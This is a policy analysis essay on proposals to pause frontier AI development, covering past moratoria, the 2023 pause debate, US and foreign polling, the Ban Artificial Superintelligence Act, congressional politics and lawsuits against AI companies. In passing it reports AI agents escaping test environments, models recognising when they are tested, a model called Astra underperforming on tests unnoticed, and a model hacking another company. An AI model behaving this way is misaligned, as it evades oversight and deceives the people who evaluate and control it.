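The biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium were among those who would have done the experiments. In February 1975, at a conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed on safety precautions, with stricter ones for more dangerous experiments. The US government issued formal guidelines the next year and later relaxed many of them. The feared epidemics never came, either because the precautions worked or because the danger was small. The moratorium gave its organisers the time they wanted to write rules under which research could continue.

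The 2014 moratorium is a weaker example of a short pause. The US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, but soon exempted several projects. The moratorium lasted until December 2017. The review process that replaced it did not settle the dispute over this research, and in 2025 the government again halted funding for such dangerous work. The 2014 moratorium also covered only government-funded research, whereas private companies fund most frontier AI.

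The nuclear cases don't simply show temporary pauses becoming permanent either. The testing moratorium collapsed before governments negotiated a treaty, so the later ban was a new decision. Germany had planned since 2002 to leave nuclear power and had postponed the date shortly before the Fukushima accident. A few selected cases can't show how often temporary pauses become permanent, but they do suggest that a pause ends more easily if the people who want to resume work help write the rules for resuming.

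Bostrom writes that a pause could also drag on because the people in charge may always prefer to wait a little longer when the launch date arrives. Later leaders may have their own reasons for delay. An expiry date would force them to vote for each extension, though a frightened public might support every one. Without an expiry date, those who want to end the pause have to win a vote, and a minority may be able to block them.

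### The conditional pause

A conditional pause would avoid some of these problems by starting only when tests showed danger. One participant in the 2023 debate gave the example of testing whether a model can copy itself and survive without human help. Testers would divide this ability into smaller tasks. If a model completed 80% of them with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop making it more capable until there was enough evidence that the danger would not materialise.

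A conditional pause resembles AI companies' responsible scaling policies, except that a government would set the rule. The rule would apply to every developer, and a company could not rewrite it when it became inconvenient. A developer would also have to persuade someone outside the company that work could resume.

Supporters of a later pause gave several reasons to prefer it to an immediate one. Researchers would have more capable models to study when it began. Like an if-then commitment, it could win support from people who disagree about the size of the risk. A rule requiring it would also be easier to pass because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. And as the evidence of danger became clearer, governments might be willing to keep the pause in place for longer.

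Critics suspected that such conditions would mainly serve to justify continuing AI development. Leahy and Gabe wrote that companies were using responsible scaling to make the race look safe. They accused members of the AI safety community of privately believing that all progress towards human-level AI should stop, while publicly supporting a compromise. Several commenters objected that a person can honestly campaign for a second-best policy because it has a better chance of passing. One commenter argued that Anthropic had a strong incentive to conclude that its models had not reached the next danger level, because it had just accepted an investment of up to $4 billion from Amazon.

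The same incentive would encourage a company to resume too soon. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself when to end its September pause. An outside regulator could reduce this problem, but would need its own tests and the staff to run them.

The trigger could also come too late, since developers test a model only after training it. Another participant in the debate warned that international agreements take years to negotiate. If governments started negotiating only when a model failed a test, they would have no agreement ready. A conditional pause therefore needs most of the preparation that an immediate one does. It also needs a threshold low enough to allow for what the tests miss.

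### The 2023 arguments after three years

The case against pausing in 2023 looks stronger now. The six-month pause that the open letter asked for would have ended that autumn, but the cyber abilities that made governments and companies hold models back appeared in 2026. Bostrom says a premature pause could backfire, because people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. The signatories could reply that a pause in 2023 would have produced laws and regulators sooner. That is possible, though six months was a short time to create them.

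Events also support Belrose's claim that safety researchers need new models. Much of what they learned in 2026 about agents that escape test environments and models that recognise when they are being tested came from systems far more capable than GPT-4. Researchers limited to GPT-4 could have speculated about these problems but would have had little chance to study them.

Her optimism has held up less well. She thought GPT-4 could hardly be much better aligned, and that training would probably remove a model's secret plans. The Hugging Face breach and Astra's ability to underperform on tests unnoticed make it harder to assume that developers would notice if a model had hidden goals of its own, though neither proves that a model has them.

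She also believed that AI would advance gradually unless a pause disrupted it, and that almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps. Progress has since sped up without a pause, partly because AI now helps build AI. If sudden progress is as dangerous as she thought, this acceleration is a reason to slow AI development, provided governments can prevent a large overhang.

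Faster progress also weakens one argument for a conditional pause. The supporter of such a pause in the 2023 debate worried less about overhang because he expected AI progress to have slowed by the time the pause was triggered. But he also predicted that clearer evidence would make people more willing to act, and there are signs that it has. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, written after the Hugging Face breach, calls a pause or slowdown fairly likely and says the breach ended the optimism of a few months earlier. Its author had supported a pause but became more wary of one after discussing it with another researcher.

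## What the public and voters want

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but far fewer want to stop it. In an AP-NORC poll covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% called the pace too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% already thought so in February, before the summer's incidents. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The Hugging Face breach and the warnings from AI companies' leaders don't seem to have changed many people's overall view of AI.

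Support for a pause is harder to measure, because pollsters offer different alternatives to it. In the table, "independent" means a university, research centre or news organisation sponsored the poll. The AI Policy Institute (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026) and the Future of Life Institute (2025), which published their own polls, both campaign for limits on AI. Data for Progress, whose poll Common Dreams reported, is a progressive firm. The other independent polls are from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives Politico's American results, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* gives those for Britain and Germany.

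| Pollster and sponsor | Type | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Should US companies stop developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", slow down, keep the same pace or go faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, same pace 14%, faster 5% |
| YouGov for CBS News | Independent | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | What should happen to AI development? | Most say slow down; "very few" want to stop it completely |
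| Public First for Politico | Independent | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Is AI good enough now, so that development should pause to reduce risks, or should it continue for "significant benefits"? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Public First for Politico | Independent | 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults in each country | The same | Pause 51% in Britain, 45% in Germany |
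| Beacon Research and Shaw & Company for Fox News | Independent | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered US voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Carefully 8 in 10, rapidly 2 in 10 |
| Data for Progress | Progressive | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Do you support a proposal to pause advanced AI until guardrails exist and to ban superintelligence? | More than two-thirds support it |
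| AI Policy Institute | Campaign | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Should the most powerful AI systems have a guaranteed off switch? | Yes 86% |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaign | Published October 2025 | US adults | Do you support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds support it |

Where a pollster's exact words are not in quotation marks, the table paraphrases the question.

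### Slower or stopped

The three independent polls from September 2026 found very different levels of support for stopping. Quinnipiac let people choose between stopping and slowing down, and 30% chose to stop. The last two figures in that row come from Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Politico offered no middle option, so people who wanted to slow down had to choose between a pause and carrying on, and 48% chose a pause. Support for a complete stop was lowest in the CBS News poll.

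These polls took place within a few weeks of each other, so a change in opinion probably doesn't explain the gap. But the samples and methods also differed. A cleaner test would be to split one sample randomly in half and ask each half a different version of the question.

Supporters of a pause can accurately cite the 77% in the Quinnipiac poll who want AI development slowed or stopped, and opponents can accurately cite the 66% who chose something other than stopping. Both majorities include the 47% who want to slow down, and nobody knows which policies they would accept. Some might be happy with outside audits, while others might want a limit on how fast companies can train new models.

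The campaign polls got higher figures partly because their proposals were easier to support. A guaranteed off switch doesn't affect the public until somebody uses it. The Data for Progress poll combined a pause with a ban on superintelligence, so a supporter of only one part might have agreed to both. Opposition to superintelligence itself is fairly broad. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study by the firm Bryson Gillette in which over half of US voters opposed companies building it. But someone can oppose superintelligence and still want companies to keep improving the chatbots they sell now.

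### China, benefits and jobs

Mentioning China doesn't always reduce support for caution. In a Fox News poll that presented staying ahead of countries like China as the reason to move quickly, 8 in 10 voters still preferred a careful approach. But "careful" is vague, and voters were not told that being careful might let China win.

In March, Napolitan News (2026) reported a poll question asking whether the bigger risk was light regulation of AI companies or strict regulation that might allow a country like China to become the world leader. A plurality of 43% chose light regulation, while 33% chose strict regulation.

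Many people want both safety and competition, but most put safety first when asked to choose. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China, but 81% said safety should come before staying in the lead, according to Sada El-Balad. In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 people called keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important goal for the government, while roughly half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China.

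CBS News attributes low support for stopping AI completely to a desire to compete and hopes for medical and scientific breakthroughs. This is plausible, but it is the pollster's interpretation of the answers. Politico's question mentioned "significant benefits" without naming any, and only about 31% to 40% of respondents in the six countries it covered wanted development to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). A question about a specific cancer treatment arriving two years late might get a different answer.

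The evidence on jobs is better. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey in 11 countries that gave people different scenarios for AI at work. Demand for strict regulation was highest when AI destroyed jobs without making companies more profitable. It fell sharply when AI also created new jobs, among voters on both the left and the right. Majorities in every country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. The survey dates from spring 2024 and concerned AI in the workplace, so it can't show how people would respond to a pause in frontier AI development, but it does show that many people's support for strict rules depends on what they expect to happen to jobs.

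### Agreement and priority

People can support a pause in a poll without considering it when they vote. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 40% of registered voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll called government action on AI regulation extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent, but they did not have to rank AI against other problems. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes a Marquette poll in Wisconsin that did compare issues. Voters there ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, even though most opposed the centres.

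The fear behind most calls for a pause is also less common than other fears about AI. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 73% saw a high risk of hacking and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A government could respond to several of these concerns without a pause.

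Voters also need to see a difference between candidates on an issue before it can affect their choice. The Los Angeles Times reported that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, although 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it. Opinions may also be unsettled. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports that a third of the people in Politico's poll had never used AI software or had done so extremely rarely. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, argues that people have come to fear AI before gaining much experience with it. Using AI more might reassure them, though it could also give them new reasons to worry.

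### The November 2026 midterms

In an NBC News exit poll for the US midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, split this into 23% who said crucial and 33% who said major, but they describe the question as being about data centres alone. If they are right, the poll is even weaker evidence of voters' views on AI research.

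The 23% is the more useful figure, because voters can consider several issues major at once. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy were voters' top concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

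Democrats who ran partly on a moratorium on data centres won the governorships of Texas and Georgia. But in Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had already said the state would stop issuing permits for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, argued that this pause existed "in name only", so both candidates claimed to be holding back construction. Democrats also did well across the country, so it is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed.

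Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August survey of 1,000 adults. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the analysis accounted for partisanship, ideology and demographics. That fits the theory that the issue won votes, but some people may instead have adopted their preferred candidate's position on data centres.

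### How many ballot measures passed

Voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 measures to restrict data centres in 10 states, according to the best available count, from Ballotpedia and CNBC. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. These totals come from trackers because no national authority counts local ballot measures. Talking Points Memo also reports 40 of 41, but it includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage. Without that measure, its count would be 39 of 40.

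Lower figures come mostly from election night. Stateline, citing another tracker, reported that 33 measures had passed or were leading, with about a dozen uncounted. That suggests a total of around 45, so the trackers probably differed in which measures they included. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that voters had passed "over 40", slightly more than the Ballotpedia count supports.

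Some of the successful measures banned data centres or temporarily stopped construction, while others limited energy use, required voters' approval for new sites or only advised officials to act. Ohio had 21 of the 41, and communities without a dispute over a data centre had little reason to hold a vote. The results therefore show that local voters usually reject data centres when asked, but they don't measure national opinion on AI.

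### Why people oppose data centres

A vote against a data centre is weak evidence of support for halting AI research because the voter may only want cheaper electricity or a quieter neighbourhood. By November 2025, Georgia's main power company had raised bills six times in two years, to an average of $175 a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Voters’ Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). Democrats won two seats on the state's utility commission that month.

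The share of people who cite electricity bills as a reason to oppose data centres depends on how pollsters ask. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 65% of adults opposed a data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). The August survey in Talking Points Memo also found 65% opposed, but it asked people to explain why in their own words. Only 10% singled out utility costs, while 28% mentioned the environment, 15% mentioned their quality of life, and 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. People may agree that bills matter when a pollster suggests it, even if bills aren't the first thing they think of.

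On those figures, a minority of people who oppose data centres do so because they distrust AI, and someone who distrusts AI doesn't necessarily want to halt research. There is some evidence that views on AI and data centres are more widely connected. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose a local data centre, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. The ABC News poll found that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, so people are not only objecting to data centres in their own neighbourhoods.

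Voters give up much less by rejecting a data centre than by supporting a pause. The town may lose tax revenue, but residents avoid the noise and possibly higher bills, and they can keep using the same AI products. The developer can build in another state and continue its research there. A national pause would stop that research anywhere in the country, and its drawbacks would affect people who have never lived near a data centre.

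### Support for a pause with visible costs

Support for restricting AI generally falls as the stated drawback becomes more serious. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In Politico's poll, 53% of Canadians and Britons would accept their country falling behind in AI if development were safer, Magyar Nemzet reports. Neither country leads in AI, so their citizens have less to give up. Nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters thought the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to Irtafax. The same voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40% when the question did not mention competition.

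A pause in the United States could begin with more supporters than opponents. A Politico poll found supporters ahead by 17 points, but the 22% who did not know could reverse that lead. A slowdown with binding safety standards would begin with much stronger support. These polls can't show whether support for either policy would last if retirement savings fell, AI companies cut jobs or a Chinese model overtook the American ones, because the downsides in the questions are general and respondents had not yet experienced them.

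## What governments and legislators are willing to do

A politician can agree with worried voters without committing to anything. Actions are better evidence of what a government will accept, especially if they are difficult or politically risky. A speech takes little effort or risk, as does a bill that its sponsors don't expect to pass. A vote puts legislators on record, a law needs a majority and officials to enforce it, and an order that takes a product off the market provokes a company with the money and lawyers to fight it. The table gives the strongest American example of each by the end of November 2026.

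| Action | Strongest example | Effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a permanent ban on superintelligence | None |
| Bill | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None unless it passes |
| Vote in Congress | The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against blocking state AI laws | States stayed free to regulate |
| Law | Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits | Duties begin in 2027 and 2028 |
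| Order | The export control order against Anthropic | Two models went offline, one of them for 18 days |

The order came from the Trump administration, which also makes the loudest statements against restricting AI.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders introduced S. 5493 on 23 September and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 the next day, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

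The bill combines the permanent ban with an immediate pause in advanced AI development. The pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same level as in the EU's AI Act and a tenth of the level in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies could not release models they had been holding back. Read literally, these rules would also stop a company from retraining a model to fix a safety flaw, even if the model was already on sale.

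The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. With no fixed end date, officials could shorten or prolong it. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules, while a Senate that liked it could refuse to confirm the president's nominees. Even officials who wanted to finish promptly would have trouble hiring AI specialists.

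Under Casar and Sanders's bill, once the pause ended, companies would submit their plans to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, have criticised Amodei's plan to approve models one at a time. According to Common Dreams, they argue that regulators don't know how to judge what dangers a model might pose later, so approval could give risky work official endorsement. The same objection applies to the approvals in the bill.

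The penalties are far heavier than those in any state law. People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could face legal action that forces it to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

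### What the ban would cover

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary for the announcement, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the same day, OpenAI released Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals people at most mental work. A ban on systems that match human performance might therefore have covered a model already on the market. The bill they introduced defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses people across most fields or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

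But the bill also restricts systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, and modify the system's own functions. Crowell & Moring list others, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured computer systems, and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down.

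Some current models arguably have several of these abilities. Astra broke into well-protected software in OpenAI's tests, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Removing them without damaging useful ones would be hard, because a model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. The permanent part of the bill could therefore restrict today's frontier models as well as hypothetical future systems.

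### Supporters and opponents

The bill's known sponsors are Sanders, an independent, and the Democrats Casar, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona and Ro Khanna of California. By comparison, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. The House version of the ban went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the Senate version to the Commerce Committee. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, it will expire and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

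The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the present path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Neither man spoke for his employer, and both took some professional risk by supporting a law that could end their employers' main line of work.

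AI company leaders have also asked for regulation, but a company's lobbying is better evidence of what it will accept. Bullock praised Amodei's November essay but pointed out that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. According to Bullock, Anthropic's defenders say the company backed it by mistake, which he doesn't find plausible. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong safety laws in practice. To test this, he suggested that someone write the bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

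ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, opposed the bill, calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and keep prices high for American families. Some campaigners for AI safety also thought the bill went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Two months later, his group asked a court to freeze development at five companies.

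### Congress before the election

Republican leaders controlled what Congress voted on in September 2026, and none of them promised a vote on regulating AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police" and were free to slow down if they wished. He ruled out a moratorium because he believed the United States would lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He accepted the first half of watchful waiting, company self-monitoring, but named no danger that would make him want the government to intervene.

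Senate leaders were less hostile to regulation but were not acting any faster. Majority Leader John Thune was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would win support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal that was ready for a vote. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, said his committee was working hard on the issue but would need bipartisan agreement. Senator Thom Tillis, who was about to retire, wanted the industry to write its own rules first, some of which Congress could then make law. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at that day's policy lunch.

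A bipartisan group of ten House members asked leaders to speed up the pending AI bills, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on their testing bill, writing that the summer's incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. The bill had been in the Commerce Committee since September 2025, and by June 2026 only one of the committee's 28 members had co-sponsored it, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

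Legislators also had little time to act. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, noted that the House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the election. He added that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and that the two parties now cooperate on major laws mainly after a crisis. In 2021 and 2022, after the Capitol attack and the worst of the pandemic, Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. AI has not yet caused harm on that scale.

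### What Trump opposes

President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September and compared them to the investigations against him. He told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seemed to mean AI in general, because he had just told officials to replace "artificial" with "super" in government documents. The speech is clear evidence that he opposes slowing AI down, but not that he has considered and rejected the arguments about systems far more capable than people.

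In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The Fable order fits this view. Trump's administration will stop a model when officials think they have a reason, but he resists laws that would set general limits or tell the executive when to act. Companies therefore can't count on his words to protect them from a shutdown, nor can advocates of a pause take the Fable order as a sign that he would accept one.

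### A Democratic Congress and a presidential veto

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Trump will be president until January 2029. If he vetoes a bill, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. With the smallest outright majorities, 51 Senate seats and 218 House seats, Democrats would need nine Republican senators to pass most bills, and 16 Republican senators and 72 Republican representatives to override a veto. A pause that Trump opposed would therefore need broad Republican support, which no such bill has had.

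Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Ansari wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence to be the party's first priority. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, has instead pointed to Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act as an example of what Democrats are doing on AI. Crowell & Moring describe several other plans:

- Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards exists.
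- Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement and create an independent safety agency.
- Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state senator and will now join the House, wants federal safety standards that outsiders verify.
- Senator Mark Warner would have a federal standards agency lead the testing of AI models.
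- William Lawrence, a representative-elect from Michigan who campaigned against local data centres, has called for a pause in AI development.

Two of these five plans would ban a particular kind of AI, and one would pause development. The other two are closer to the licensing and testing that Amodei wants, and are more likely to attract Republicans. Crowell & Moring expect bipartisan interest to create some openings for legislation, but think the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. They also think the outgoing Congress may restrict exports of AI chips, which would make a later pause easier to enforce against China.

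The new majority can do some things without the president. Its committee chairs can hold hearings, demand documents from AI companies and call votes on bills that Republican leaders would have kept off the floor. Ted Lieu, a member of the Democratic leadership in the House, has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Public votes would at least show how many legislators support a pause.

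In the weeks after the election, the Senate voted on data centres but not on AI models. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change the federal permitting process and protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. The bill let senators from both parties respond to the anger over electricity bills without deciding anything about frontier AI.

### The attempts to stop development in court

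On 12 November, four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI (CBS News, *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*). They want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

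They base their case on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair business practices. They argue that the companies violate the state's policies on developing frontier AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They rely heavily on the companies' own statements as evidence, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. They also cite a California law that prevents an AI developer from defending itself by saying the AI caused the harm autonomously.

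The companies have a strong reply on the first of these policies. When California's legislature regulated frontier AI, it chose to require disclosure without limiting what companies may build. A judge may therefore hesitate to read a stricter rule into a general law about unfair competition.

An injunction would also be hard to apply. Models improve unevenly, so the court would need a way to decide whether a new one was more capable overall. Each company would have a different ceiling, which would preserve the leader's advantage. It isn't obvious whether OpenAI's best current model is the Astra it sells or the stronger GPT-6.1 Astra it has held back. Developers not bound by the injunction would be free to catch up.

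Some state governments, as well as campaigners, have asked courts to restrict AI development. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

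These officials have gone further than Congress by asking a court to restrict development at a named company. But both sets of cases began with claims that ChatGPT had harmed users, for example by encouraging teenagers to hurt themselves. A judge who accepted those claims could order OpenAI to change the product without restricting its research. Florida's motion was still pending when the non-profits sued. OpenAI had responded to the motion by pointing out that it had already paused training its most capable models.

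### Britain, the European Union and China

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how governments' concern about AI safety in 2023 faded within two years. In 2025, the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name. Kraus attributes the change partly to the Trump administration, but also to lobbying, competition with China and the growing profits from AI.

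France changed its position before Trump returned to office. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the companies developing those models should regulate themselves. In between, the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the act could kill the company. A government may find strict rules less attractive once it has a frontier company of its own to protect.

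The British government has kept postponing a decision on frontier AI legislation. It called such legislation premature in 2024, and Kraus found it still delaying in 2025, when it instead published a plan to exploit AI's opportunities. An official update in September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. That month, backbench MP Alex Sobel unveiled a proposal to ban superintelligence, but backbench proposals rarely become law without the government's support.

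The EU withdrew a proposed AI liability law in 2025 and later postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. But it let the Commission's powers over general-purpose models take effect on schedule in August 2026. European legislators were evidently more willing to ease rules for ordinary businesses than to give up control over the most capable models. The Commission has not yet shown that it would order a major model off the market.

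China readily regulates its AI companies' products, and new rules on chatbots that imitate people took effect in July 2026. Such rules protect users and don't limit how capable a model may become. Trump has claimed that President Xi Jinping announced China would do nothing to hinder AI, though Trump had his own reasons for making that claim.

The two countries agreed to begin an AI dialogue after Xi's visit to Washington in September. Under President Biden, they had already held talks in Geneva and agreed to limit AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. These are useful beginnings, but talks commit neither side to much. Khanna asked for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, which would be much better evidence that either government was willing to accept limits.

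### Whether incidents change what governments do

Two events in 2026 can be roughly compared. Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm before it had done any known harm, while the Hugging Face breach was an actual attack.

The White House responded with voluntary measures both to Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview and to the breach Hugging Face disclosed. The testing process came in June, about two months after the restriction, and the accord came in September, 75 days after the disclosure. The year's only binding federal order, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, followed a demonstration by Amazon's researchers rather than an accident.

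The breach had more effect on legislators. Sanders's office cited it, Anthropic's three breaches, and the hacking of another company by one of Meta's models to justify the ban. But legislators had already written or proposed much of what they now promoted, including the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the AI Kill Switch Act.

September's activity also had causes other than the breach, which Congress had known about for almost two months. Solender links the sudden bipartisan effort to current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had publicly warned the week before that the companies' products might threaten human existence. Legislators may need people they trust to explain why an incident matters, and an incident helps legislation most when someone has already drafted a bill.

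### Barnett's forecast

In late 2023 Matthew Barnett, who also thought a pause might never end, argued that people worried about AI risk were wrong to expect society to ignore it. He expected governments to regulate AI by default and to tighten the rules as AI became more capable and the public more afraid. He was more concerned that they would regulate badly, so he urged campaigners to focus on the quality of regulation rather than on whether it happened.

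Barnett was right that AI would get more attention. Most Americans now want slower AI development, and AI safety has become an election issue. Three large states and the EU now have binding rules for frontier developers, though none of them did when he wrote. Nine states are also suing AI companies.

Barnett was less accurate about the path, since governments did not simply become stricter as AI advanced. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of the signs Barnett had relied on, and the retreat that Kraus describes came while models were improving quickly. Barnett also said that governments would overwhelmingly adopt reasonable-looking rules against the most obvious risks. In the United States, no law yet sets a safety standard for frontier models, and the president opposes one. Whether his forecast of substantial regulation has come true depends on whether disclosure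 and audits count as substantial.

His worry about hasty rules has mostly not come true in the cautious state laws, but it fits the Fable order better.

Barnett gave a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would require sensible measures to detect deception in the most powerful models, such as testing them in simulations or examining their internal workings. California already requires companies to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but it doesn't require them to look for such cases.
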